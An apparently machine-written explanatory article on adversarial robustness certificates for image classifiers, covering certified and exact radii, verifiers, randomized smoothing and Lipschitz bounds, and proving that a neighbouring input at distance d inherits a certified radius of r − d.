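# What a robustness certificate at one input implies for nearby inputs that were never checked

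## What a certificate at one input states

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 30". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but in 2013 researchers reported that they could flip a network's label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers then developed defences, which stronger attacks broke. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) compare this cycle to a game of cat and mouse in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*.

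A robustness certificate is one way out of that cycle. It is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one input, whatever method an attacker uses to search that region. Testing can't prove this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. But the proof is about a small region around one input, and a classifier in use receives inputs that nobody has checked. How much the proof implies for those inputs depends on exactly what it covers.

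### Scores, distances and local robustness

For each input, a classifier computes a score (or logit) for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, and the label changes when an input crosses it.

For example, suppose the input is a pair of numbers (u, v). Class A gets the score 3u + 4v − 5, and class B always gets 0. At the input (3, 4), class A scores 20, so the label is A and the margin is 20. The decision boundary is the line 3u + 4v = 5.

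"Nearby" depends on how distance is measured. L2 distance is straight-line distance, while L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The norm ball B(x, r) is the set of all inputs within distance r of x under the chosen measure. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An L-infinity radius of 0.007 allows changing every pixel at once by less than two levels each.

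A classifier f is locally robust at x with radius r if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

The "for all" applies to x′ only. Someone picks x first, and the claim is then about everything in the ball around that x. A certificate for a second photograph is a separate theorem with its own proof. Refuting the claim takes just one x′ in the ball with a different label, which is a counterexample. (Putting a "for all" in front of x as well gives global robustness, a much stronger demand that only makes sense with an exception for inputs near the decision boundary.)

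### One question and two radii

Many verification programs take a classifier, an input and a radius that the user picked, and return yes or no. A yes at radius 3 means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within distance 3 of the original, so it also covers every smaller radius. It does not show whether the label first changes at a distance of 3.1 or 300.

The exact radius is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as an infimum:

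r* = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

A certified radius is any radius for which somebody has proved local robustness. If the proof is valid, the certified radius cannot exceed r*, but it can be much smaller.

In the toy case, the exact L2 radius at (3, 4) is the distance to the boundary line, which is 20/5 = 4. A query therefore returns yes at radius 3 and no at radius 5. The point (0, 0) is a counterexample for radius 5, because it lies exactly 5 away and class A scores −5 there. A conservative method might certify only 2.5. That certificate is valid, but it doesn't mark where the label flips, since the label holds out to 4.

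Repeated yes-or-no queries can narrow the range that contains the exact radius. After the no at 5, queries at 2.5 and 3.75 return yes and a query at 4.375 returns no, so r* lies between 3.75 and 4.375. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this bisection as a theoretical way to obtain a certified radius using a verifier. Each step requires one full verification.

### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

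A method is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains a change of label. A positive answer from an unsound method is strong evidence, but it is not a certificate. For example, SobolBox, a tool entered in the 2026 edition of the annual verification contest VNN-COMP, samples points in the permitted region and uses an optimiser to push the most promising ones towards extreme outputs. It reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these positive answers high-confidence but unsound, since the search can miss a violation. The contest penalises wrong answers heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

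Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves local robustness for the stated ball or returns a counterexample. An incomplete method may do neither, so its failure to certify a ball is only weak evidence that the ball contains a counterexample. The ball may be safe, but the proof technique too crude to show it. When a sound incomplete method does certify a ball, the guarantee is the same as one from a complete verifier.

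The use of "complete" varies. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) call a radius "complete" if any larger radius would include an input with a different label. By that definition, the radius 4 in the toy case is sound and complete, while 2.5 is only sound. "Exact" is a less confusing word than "complete" for describing a radius.

### Where certificates come from

Complete verifiers work on one instance at a time. In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property (say, one image and one radius) and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, computing upper and lower limits on each neuron's output that hold for every input in the ball. At the last layer, this gives a lower limit on the predicted class's score minus each rival's score. If that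 limit is positive for every rival, the proof is finished. If it isn't, the limits may just be too loose, so branch and bound splits the problem into cases, for instance according to whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each case separately, where tighter limits are possible.

Complete verification of networks built from ReLU units (neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative) is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time on bad cases. In practice, a complete verifier that hits its time limit returns "unknown". Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested ten networks on 100 images of handwritten digits each, giving α,β-CROWN five minutes per property. On average it verified 81.6% of the images at an L-infinity radius of 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008. So a certificate at one radius is a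 poor guide to whether the verifier can certify a slightly larger radius.

Another way to certify a radius is to use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of distance in the input. Dividing the margin at x by a multiple of this constant gives a certified radius, because the input must move at least that far before the runner-up class can catch up. A large margin and a small constant therefore give a large radius. Brau and colleagues stress that this takes little computation, since one ordinary run of the network produces both the label and the radius. The constant must be valid, but also small enough for the radius to be useful. For a network trained in the usual way, the easy estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers and is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius tiny. Designers therefore constrain the layers to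 keep the constant small from the start, and train for large margins.

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a new one. Cohen and colleagues take any base classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and return the most frequent label. Suppose the base classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's label is constant at every L2 distance below

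(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 the radius is about 0.64. A program can only estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the certificate carries a small probability of error that the user sets in advance. It also covers only the smoothed classifier. The base network may have no robustness worth mentioning at the same input.

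### A stable label can be a wrong label

The definition of local robustness does not include the true label, so f(x′) = f(x) can hold even when f(x) is wrong. A constant function, which returns the same label for every input, is locally robust everywhere at every radius, as *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) points out, but it is useless as a classifier.

Cullen and colleagues apply this point to security. A certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It is often described as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the input at the centre may itself be adversarial. Suppose an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network returns "speed limit 30" by a wide margin. A certifier run on that picture will still produce a radius. Every input within that radius then gets the same wrong label,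 and the nearest input with a different label may well be one that the network classifies correctly.

To conclude that the network is correct at a neighbour x′ of x, we need to know that its label at x is correct and that neither its label nor the true class changes between x and x′. The certificate guarantees only that the network's label doesn't change. The true class usually stays constant over the tiny balls used in practice, but a large enough ball around a picture of a 3 will contain some pictures that a person would call an 8.

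Wrong predictions can also have certificates. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, by Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, reports how often this happens on traffic-sign images. In its summary example, accepting only predictions certified at a small radius cuts the share of images with an accepted correct label from about 90% to 80%, and the share with an accepted wrong label from about 8% to 2%. This makes certification a useful filter, since it removes roughly three quarters of the errors and a ninth of the correct answers. But the link between certification and correctness is purely a correlation, and about 2 images in 100 still get a wrong label that is provably stable within that radius.

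The correlation can reverse for inputs unlike the training data. Franco and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, under mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor gives a point with a valid certificate. In their numerical example, the radius grows in proportion to the factor. Real images can't be scaled that far because pixel values are limited, but Franco and colleagues saw a related effect in one traffic-sign network that they had trained with extra images from outside its task. Photographs of animals and vehicles received certificates more readily than traffic signs did.

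Published results usually avoid the problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly labeled by the classifier and certified at a stated radius. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Computing certified accuracy requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for new images the classifier receives in use.

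### A second photograph of the same object

Suppose a sound method has certified a photograph x of a stop sign, with the right label and radius r. A moment later the camera takes another photograph x′ of the same sign, and nobody runs the method on x′. Let d be the distance between the two images.

Whenever d is less than r, the new photograph x′ has the same label by definition. If d is much smaller than r, x′ lies well inside the ball and has a guaranteed radius of its own, smaller than r. If d is only just below r, that radius is close to zero, and a small further disturbance in the worst direction can take x′ outside the certified region.

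If d is larger than r, the certificate does not determine whether the unchecked input has the same label. For example, the toy certificate at (3, 4) has radius 2.5. The input (1.2, 1.6) is 3 away, outside the certified ball, but still has label A because the exact radius is 4. The input (9, 12) is 10 away and also has label A, while (0, 0) is 5 away and has label B.

For real photographs, the new image will probably fall outside the certified radius more often than a reader would expect from the word "nearby". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Brightening every number by one level out of 255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.5, which is beyond a certified radius of 1.0, although no viewer would notice the change. The same change is only 0.004 in L-infinity distance and would fit inside a radius of 0.007. Moving the camera enough to shift the image sideways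 by one pixel can produce an L-infinity distance close to 1, because some pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge change by nearly the full range.

Predicted labels do change outside the certified region. When Franco and colleagues rotated their test images by random angles of up to 30 degrees, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 92.7% to 63.8%. The accuracy of a network trained against small L-infinity perturbations fell from 90.8% to 71.9%.

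## What every sound certificate implies inside its own ball

An unchecked image inside a certified ball has a guaranteed radius equal to the certified radius minus its distance from the certified image. The proof is short and applies to any classifier and any sound certification method.

### The containment proof

Suppose a sound method has certified an input x at radius r, and an unchecked input y lies at distance d from x, with d less than r. Let z be any input within r − d of y. The triangle inequality states that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z:

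‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖ + ‖z − y‖ ≤ d + (r − d) = r.

The ball B(y, r − d) lies inside the certified ball B(x, r), so every z within r − d of y has the label f(x). The input y is in the certified ball too, so f(y) = f(x). Every such z therefore has the same label as y, which means f is locally robust at y with radius r − d.

In the toy case, a conservative method certified the input (3, 4) at radius 2.5. The input (2.4, 3.2) is 1 away, so it inherits a safe radius of 1.5 without any computation at that input. Its exact radius is 3.

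The argument works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as long as r and d are both measured that way. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) studies attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount, so distance is the number of pixels that differ. If a certificate covers changes to any 10 pixels, an image that differs from the original in 3 pixels has a guarantee against changes to any 7.

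### The method matters only through the radius it proves

The proof uses only the fact that the label is constant on B(x, r). A certificate from a complete verifier therefore implies no more about y than one from a crude method with the same r, but a complete verifier can often prove a larger r. *LEVIS* (2024) compares an exact solver with a bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, on networks trained to approximate power-flow calculations for an electricity grid. The solver proved an L-infinity radius of 16.24, and the Lipschitz bound proved 4.52. An input at distance 4 from the centre would inherit a radius of 12.24 from the solver's ball and 0.52 from the Lipschitz ball. At distance 5, it would inherit 11.24 from the solver's ball and nothing from the Lipschitz ball.

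The same reasoning applies to regions of any shape. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that an edit to a small network removes one skill and preserves another over a whole region of inputs. Their first proposition is that a claim that holds on a region also holds on every part of it. They used this for a small transformer whose real inputs are sequences of discrete tokens. An exact encoding of the separate sequences exceeded their time budget, so they proved the claim for a continuous region that contains all the sequences, which implies it for each one.

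The small probability of error in a randomized-smoothing certificate doesn't grow with the number of neighbours, because if the certificate at x is correct, every radius inherited from it is correct too.

An inherited radius can be larger than the radius a method finds by examining the input directly. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, uses this to enlarge certificates. The smoothing formula gives the largest radius that the class probabilities at x alone can support, but the probabilities at a second input are extra information. If the certified ball around that second input encloses the ball around x, then x can inherit a larger radius than its own. The program moves the second input step by step to increase the inherited radius. It doesn't have to find the best position, because any value above the original radius is an improvement. With two refinements,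 one using a third ball and one using the limits on pixel values, the technique enlarged the certificates of more than 80% of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs, and the average gain was 5%.

If a certifier run at y returns a radius smaller than r − d, the inherited radius of r − d still holds. Both radii are valid, and the larger one is more useful.

### Why no larger radius follows from the certificate alone

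A cleverer argument can't extract more than r − d from the same certificate. Draw a line from x through y and extend it until it leaves the certified ball. The exit point is

s = x + (r/d)(y − x),

which is r − d away from y, and no point on the surface of the ball is closer. Now take a classifier that returns label A everywhere in B(x, r) and label B everywhere outside. The certificate at x is true of this classifier, yet a move from y to just past s changes the label. Any promise at y larger than r − d would therefore be false for at least one classifier with a valid certificate at x.

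That classifier is contrived, but an ordinary two-class linear classifier gives the same result for L2 distance if its decision boundary lies just beyond s, perpendicular to the line. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing such a classifier leaves every label unchanged and that their formula, given the true probabilities, certifies a radius equal to the distance to the boundary.

The toy classifier is linear too. Suppose a method certifies its exact radius of 4 at (3, 4). Any neighbour at distance 1 then inherits a radius of 3. The exact radius is 3 at (2.4, 3.2), directly towards the boundary, 4 at (3.8, 3.4), parallel to the boundary, and 5 at (3.6, 4.8), directly away from it. The certificate doesn't include the direction of the boundary, so the inherited radius has to hold even for a neighbour directly towards it.

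When d equals r, the input y lies on the surface of the ball. It still has the certified label, but the label can change immediately beyond the surface, so the certificate implies no positive radius around y. (The smoothing formula covers only distances strictly below r, so it doesn't guarantee even the label of y itself.) When d is greater than r, the certificate doesn't determine the label of y, because a classifier that returns A everywhere and one that returns A only inside the ball both satisfy it.

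Repeating this inference never extends the guarantee beyond the original ball B(x, r). If y inherits a radius from x and another input w lies inside y's ball, then w inherits a radius from y, but w's ball also lies inside B(x, r). Extending the guarantee requires another certificate (overlapping certified balls can jointly cover more) or information about the classifier that the certificate doesn't contain, such as a Lipschitz constant.

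The guaranteed radius at a nearby input can be larger than the one found by subtraction when part of the certified ball lies outside the range of permitted inputs, which for pixel values is usually 0 to 1. Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, certified at x = 0.7 with radius 0.5. The certificate covers everything from 0.2 to 1. The input y = 0.9 is 0.2 away from x, so subtraction gives a radius of 0.3. But the certificate covers every permitted input above 0.9, and the nearest uncovered input is just under 0.2, so the guaranteed radius at y is 0.7. At y = 0.5, the nearest uncovered input is also just under 0.2, so the radius is still 0.3. Cullen and colleagues use this fact in one of their refinements, since part of the certified ball lies outside the permitted range for most images.

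With L-infinity distance, clipping pixel values to their allowed range rarely extends the guarantee around y beyond r − d. It helps only if every pixel value that could carry y out of the certified ball at distance r − d is already at its limit, because one value with room to move is enough to leave the ball.

### The exact radius changes by at most the distance moved

The inherited radius is a lower limit on what holds at y. The exact radius at y has an upper limit as well:

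r*(x) − d ≤ r*(y) ≤ r*(x) + d.

To prove this, suppose x and y have the same label. Any input w with a different label from x also has a different label from y, and its distance from y is at most its distance from x plus d. Taking w as close to x as possible gives r*(y) ≤ r*(x) + d, and swapping x and y gives r*(x) ≤ r*(y) + d. If x and y have different labels, each is a counterexample for the other, so both exact radii lie between 0 and d and differ by at most d.

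A failed query therefore also gives information about neighbouring inputs. Bisection in the toy case placed the exact radius at (3, 4) between 3.75 and 4.375, so every input at distance 1 from that point has an exact radius between 2.75 and 5.375.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove the bound for two classes and L2 distance, and then draw a statistical conclusion from it. (They call the exact radius the margin, a word that elsewhere usually means a gap between scores. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) it is the "maximum safe radius".) Because the exact radius changes slowly, it can't vary wildly over data that are sufficiently concentrated. If the data distribution satisfies a condition known as isoperimetry, the share of inputs whose exact radius falls at least t below the average is at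 most

exp(−n t² / 2c),

where n is the number of values in an input and c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian data satisfy the condition, but for photographs it is an assumption. The result also requires the average exact radius, which is expensive to find for a real network, and it limits the share of fragile inputs without identifying them. A particular unchecked y could be one of them.

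The two-sided bound holds for exact radii but not necessarily for certified radii. Cohen and colleagues show that for any tiny number τ, there is a smoothed classifier that returns the same label everywhere, and so has an infinite exact radius, but for which their formula certifies only τ at some input. A sharp drop in certified radius from x to y may therefore reflect only a loose proof at y, with no change of label nearby.

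*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) uses the slow change of the exact radius to construct class scores that certify that radius. It gives the predicted class a score equal to the input's distance from the decision boundary and gives every other class zero. The labels stay the same, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so dividing the margin by that limit gives the exact radius. This shows that such scores exist, but computing them requires finding the exact radius at every input.

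### How large a radius to certify

In practice the required radius usually comes first. Suppose an application needs robustness at radius ε for an unchecked input y at distance d from x. Since y inherits r − d, the certificate at x is enough only if

r ≥ ε + d.

Ignoring clipping, a certificate with radius exactly ε at x does not guarantee radius-ε robustness at any other input, however close. To guarantee radius-ε robustness at every input within distance D of x, the certificate at x needs a radius of at least ε + D.

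A certificate that guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.006 at every neighbour within 0.002 (half of one brightness level) must be proved at a radius of 0.008. In Le and Cao's tests, requiring the extra distance cut the share of usable images from about four in five to fewer than one in four.

The same accounting explains a halving in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Start with a detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject an input. Suppose it accepts x with the correct label, and for every altered version within ε it either rejects or returns the correct label. The paper turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input at distance up to ε/2 from x, the new classifier searches within a further ε/2 for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search can always succeed, because x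 itself is within reach. Whatever it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the label is correct. The alteration uses half of the detector's guarantee and the search uses the other half, which leaves a classifier robust at ε/2. (The search may take an impractical amount of time.)

### A one-level shift in a colour image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a sound method certifies such an image x at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, so the label survives any change of up to 8 brightness levels in every value at once. A second image, y, is x with every value one level brighter. We assume that no value is close enough to the ends of the range for clipping to matter.

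The L-infinity distance between the images is 1/255, so y inherits a radius of 7/255. An attacker who can alter every value of y by up to 7 levels can't change the label. That looks like a small loss, but a comparison of volumes gives a startlingly different impression. An L-infinity ball is a cube, and here both 8/255 balls have sides 16 levels long. The cube around y sits one level higher in every coordinate, so the cubes share 15 of the 16 levels in each. The fraction of y's cube that lies in the certified one is

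(15/16)^3072 ≈ 10⁻⁸⁶.

Practically all of the 8/255 ball around y is outside the certified region.

Both facts are true because volume multiplies across coordinates, while L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change. For a random point in the cube around y, each coordinate has a 1 in 16 chance of falling in the top level, which the certified cube doesn't include. On average, about 192 of the 3,072 coordinates do, and one is enough to put the point outside the certified cube. But no coordinate exceeds the certified limit by more than one level, so shrinking the cube around y from 8 levels to 7 puts it entirely inside the certified cube.

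A worst-case guarantee depends on the distance between the two inputs, not on how much their cubes overlap. If only one of the 3,072 values changes by one level, instead of all of them, the overlap rises from almost nothing to 15/16 of each cube's volume, or about 94%. The inherited radius is still 7/255, because an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can push that one value past the certified limit.

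Even a far larger overlap wouldn't justify a claim of robustness within 8/255 of y, because one counterexample in the uncovered part would refute it. Uddin and colleagues show how small a failing region can be. They constructed an edited network that passed a test at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but their solver still found an input where the supposedly removed skill survived. Ordinary training produced the same kind of failure in 3 of 160 small networks with four or five inputs. They estimate that the failing regions in those networks occupy less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

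The figure of 10⁻⁸⁶ doesn't show that y is fragile either. Brau and colleagues note that random perturbations rarely flip a label unless they are large, so most of the uncovered points probably have the certified label too. Volume also doesn't measure which inputs a camera will deliver. Pal and colleagues point out that a randomly sampled image is extremely unlikely to be a natural one, because natural images occupy a tiny part of the space.

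The one-level brightening moves this image an L2 distance of √3072/255, or about 0.22. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore implies a certified radius of about 0.28 around the brightened image. If the certificate's radius is only 0.2, the brightened image lies outside the certified ball and the certificate implies nothing about it.

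## Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

By itself, a certificate of radius r at x guarantees only a radius of r − d at a neighbour y at distance d. A known Lipschitz constant can improve on this because it limits how fast the scores change everywhere, including around y.

### From a margin to a radius

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network gives the input x. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of F for L2 distance if

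‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The left side measures how far the whole list of scores moves, but a change of label depends on only two of them, the score of the predicted class A and the score of a rival B. If the list moves a distance t, the gap between A and B closes fastest when A falls and B rises by the same amount. Each score then changes by t/√2, so the gap closes by √2 · t.

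Changing the input by a distance δ moves the list by at most Lδ, which closes the gap by at most √2 · L · δ. The rival can't catch up until this equals the original gap. The runner-up has the smallest gap, which is the margin M(x), so the certified radius is

r(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L).

Brau and colleagues also give the formula for other Lp distances, where the factor √2 becomes the q-th root of 2, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L-infinity distance the factor is 2, because A can fall and B can rise by the full amount at once. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee for distances strictly below the radius, since the two scores can tie at the radius itself.

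In the toy classifier, class A's score is 3u + 4v − 5, which changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, and class B's score never changes, so L is 5. The margin at (3, 4) is 20, so the formula certifies a radius of 20/(5√2), or about 2.83, although the exact radius is 4. The shortfall comes from the factor √2, which allows for a rise in B's score that never happens. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a tighter variant that certifies the radius M(x)/K, where K is an upper limit on how fast the difference between any two scores changes. Here K is 5, so the certified radius is 20/5 = 4, which is exact.

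The margin alone does not determine the certified radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margins and L by ten, so the radii don't change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-56, a standard image network, had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

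### How the certificate changes from x to y

Let y lie at distance d from x. The gap between A and each rival shrinks by at most √2 · L · d on the way, so

M(y) ≥ M(x) − √2 · L · d.

If the right side is positive, y has the same label as x. Dividing by √2 · L gives

r(y) ≥ r(x) − d.

This is the same inherited radius that the containment proof gives for any sound certificate. Knowing L and the scores at x doesn't improve the guaranteed radius at y without running the network at y. The argument also works with x and y swapped, so r(y) is at most r(x) + d. A Lipschitz certified radius therefore changes by at most d between x and y, as the exact radius does, while certified radii in general can change by more.

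The improvement comes from running the network at y. L is the same for every input, so a program can compute it once, after training, and reuse it. One forward pass (an ordinary run from input to scores) then gives y's label, its margin and its own certificate.

Suppose L = 1 and the margin at x is 0.9, so the certified radius at x is 0.9/√2, or about 0.636. An input y at distance 0.2 inherits a certified radius of 0.636 − 0.2 = 0.436 without a forward pass. The margin at y can differ from the margin at x by at most √2 · 0.2, so it lies between 0.617 and 1.183. If a forward pass at y gives a margin of 1.0, the certified radius there is 0.707, larger than both the inherited radius and the radius at x. In the worst case the margin is 0.617, and the new radius equals the inherited one.

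The same calculation works outside the first ball, at any distance from x. The certificate at x implies nothing about an input z at distance 1.5, but if the network's margin at z is 0.5, then z has a certified radius of 0.354. The label at z may differ from the label at x.

Leino and colleagues measured how cheap this is by timing the certification of the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images. Their Lipschitz network took 0.4 seconds. An older method that bounds the network's outputs by solving a relaxed problem took about 42 minutes, and randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. (Their network also refuses to label an input whose margin is too small for the required radius.)

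The inherited radius is still useful for inputs that aren't available yet. A margin of √2 · L · (ε + D) at x guarantees radius ε at every input within distance D of x. With L = 1, ε = 0.14 and D = 0.2, this margin is about 0.48.

All of this requires L to be a true upper limit for the program that actually runs, including its rounding errors.

### Smoothing with fixed noise follows the same rule

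Randomized smoothing with a fixed noise level σ is also a Lipschitz certificate, as Brau and colleagues show, even though it puts no constraint on the base network. Let p_i(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives label i to a noisy copy of x, and use Φ⁻¹(p_i(x)) as the score of class i. Averaging over Gaussian noise ensures that, for any base classifier, each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, so the difference between two scores changes by at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by 2/σ gives exactly the smoothing radius of Cohen and colleagues. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit of 1/σ applies to each score separately, so the calculation has to allow for the top score falling and the second rising at the maximum rate at the same time.

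Moving a distance d therefore changes this radius by at most d. In the earlier example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1), the radius at x was 0.64. At a neighbour 0.2 away, p_A is at least 0.81, p_B is at most 0.19, and the radius is at least 0.44. In Cohen and colleagues' extreme case, the formula certifies almost nothing although the label never changes. This is consistent with the bound, because the radius can be far too small at an input but can't fall by more than the distance moved. If two reported radii differ by more than the distance between their inputs, the cause is sampling error. The argument doesn't apply to systems that choose a different noise level for each input.

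Certifying y directly takes much more computation with randomized smoothing than with a Lipschitz network, because smoothing requires a new set of samples. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), and Leino and colleagues mention up to 100,000. Each new certificate also has its own chance of being wrong, which Delattre and colleagues set at 0.001.

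The inherited radii all depend on the certificate at x, so they all hold at once with probability at least 0.999. If 1,000 neighbours are certified separately, each with the full 0.001 chance of error, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is about 63%. The separate certificates are usually larger, though, and one being wrong doesn't make the others wrong, whereas an error at x can make many of the inherited radii wrong together.

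Delattre and colleagues prove that if the base network is itself Lipschitz, the transformed scores change more slowly than the 1/σ bound allows. This supports larger radii, mainly at inputs where the top label's probability is low. They did not prove that the Lipschitz constants estimated in their experiments were high enough, so they present the larger radii as approximations, not guarantees.

### Why multiplying layers gives a loose constant

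If a network's first layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and its second by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove that, in general, the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard.

The product is accurate only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and a certified radius based on the product would be 100 times too small. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply across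 dozens of layers.

Overestimates for single layers compound in the same way. Many older networks apply the sigmoid function between layers. Luo and colleagues calculate that its exact constant is 1/4, while earlier literature gave 1. In a network with three sigmoid layers, using the older figure makes the product 64 times larger than necessary.

Delattre and colleagues found that the product of the layers' constants was 2.34 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet-110, another standard image network. Even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while changing a single pixel value by one brightness level moves the image by 0.004. When they searched small balls around inputs for the fastest change in the network's output, they found a constant of about 235. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the search gave 22 and the product was 37.

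Orthogonal matrices are the main tool for building such networks. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a product of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1. The training objective can also help. Leino and colleagues included the product bound in the network's output during training, which penalises steepness that the task doesn't need. They then searched for pairs of inputs where the scores changed fastest, to get a lower limit on the true constant. This limit was 83% of the product bound on MNIST (handwritten digits), about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. They estimate that if the lower limit on CIFAR-10 were the true constant, the network's certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%.

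### Constants that hold only near one input

The gap between 235 and 2.34 × 10¹⁰ is a good reason to look for a constant that holds only near x. Suppose a method proves that K bounds how fast the difference between any two scores changes inside B(x, R). The certified radius at x is then the smaller of M(x)/K and R, because the bound isn't proven outside that ball.

Now take an input y at distance d from x, with d less than R. The ball of radius R − d around y lies inside B(x, R), so K is valid throughout it. Running the network at y therefore certifies the radius

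r(y) = min( M(y)/K, R − d ).

For example, let K = 2, R = 0.5 and M(x) = 0.6, which certifies a radius of 0.3 at x. A neighbour at distance 0.1 inherits a radius of 0.2. If the network's margin there is 0.7, the neighbour's radius is instead 0.7/2 = 0.35, which is below the cap of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An input at distance 0.35 is outside the certified ball and inherits nothing. If its margin is also 0.7, it still gets a certificate, but the cap limits the radius to 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. Certifying an input beyond distance 0.5 requires proving a new Lipschitz constant.

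Needing that new proof is the main practical drawback. Leino and colleagues point out that a local constant differs from input to input, so a program has to compute one for each input it certifies, and the memory needed grows with the number of inputs it handles at once. A quick estimate can't replace the proof. The figure of 235 for ResNet-110 came from a search, which can miss the steepest place, so the true local constant may be higher. A certificate computed from 235 could then cover inputs that the network labels differently.

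### Whatever local constants certify, some global constant can certify too

A local constant is never larger than the global one, so for a given classifier it can certify more inputs. Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, requiring a global constant doesn't have to mean fewer certificates. If a classifier's local constants certify every input in a finite set S at radius ε, then there is another classifier that gives the same labels on S and whose single global constant certifies all of S at ε.

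The proof builds the second classifier. Two inputs in S with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and would need both labels. The new classifier gives every input the label of the nearest member of S. Its decision boundary consists of inputs that are equally far from two nearest members with different labels, so every member of S is more than ε from the boundary. (If a boundary point were within ε of any member, it would be within ε of both of its nearest members, and those two would be at most 2ε apart.)

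In the two-class case, the score of an input is its distance from this boundary divided by ε, positive for one label and negative for the other. Moving an input changes its distance from the boundary by at most the distance moved, so the score has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. At each member of S, the score has absolute value greater than 1, and dividing that value by 1/ε gives a certified radius greater than ε.

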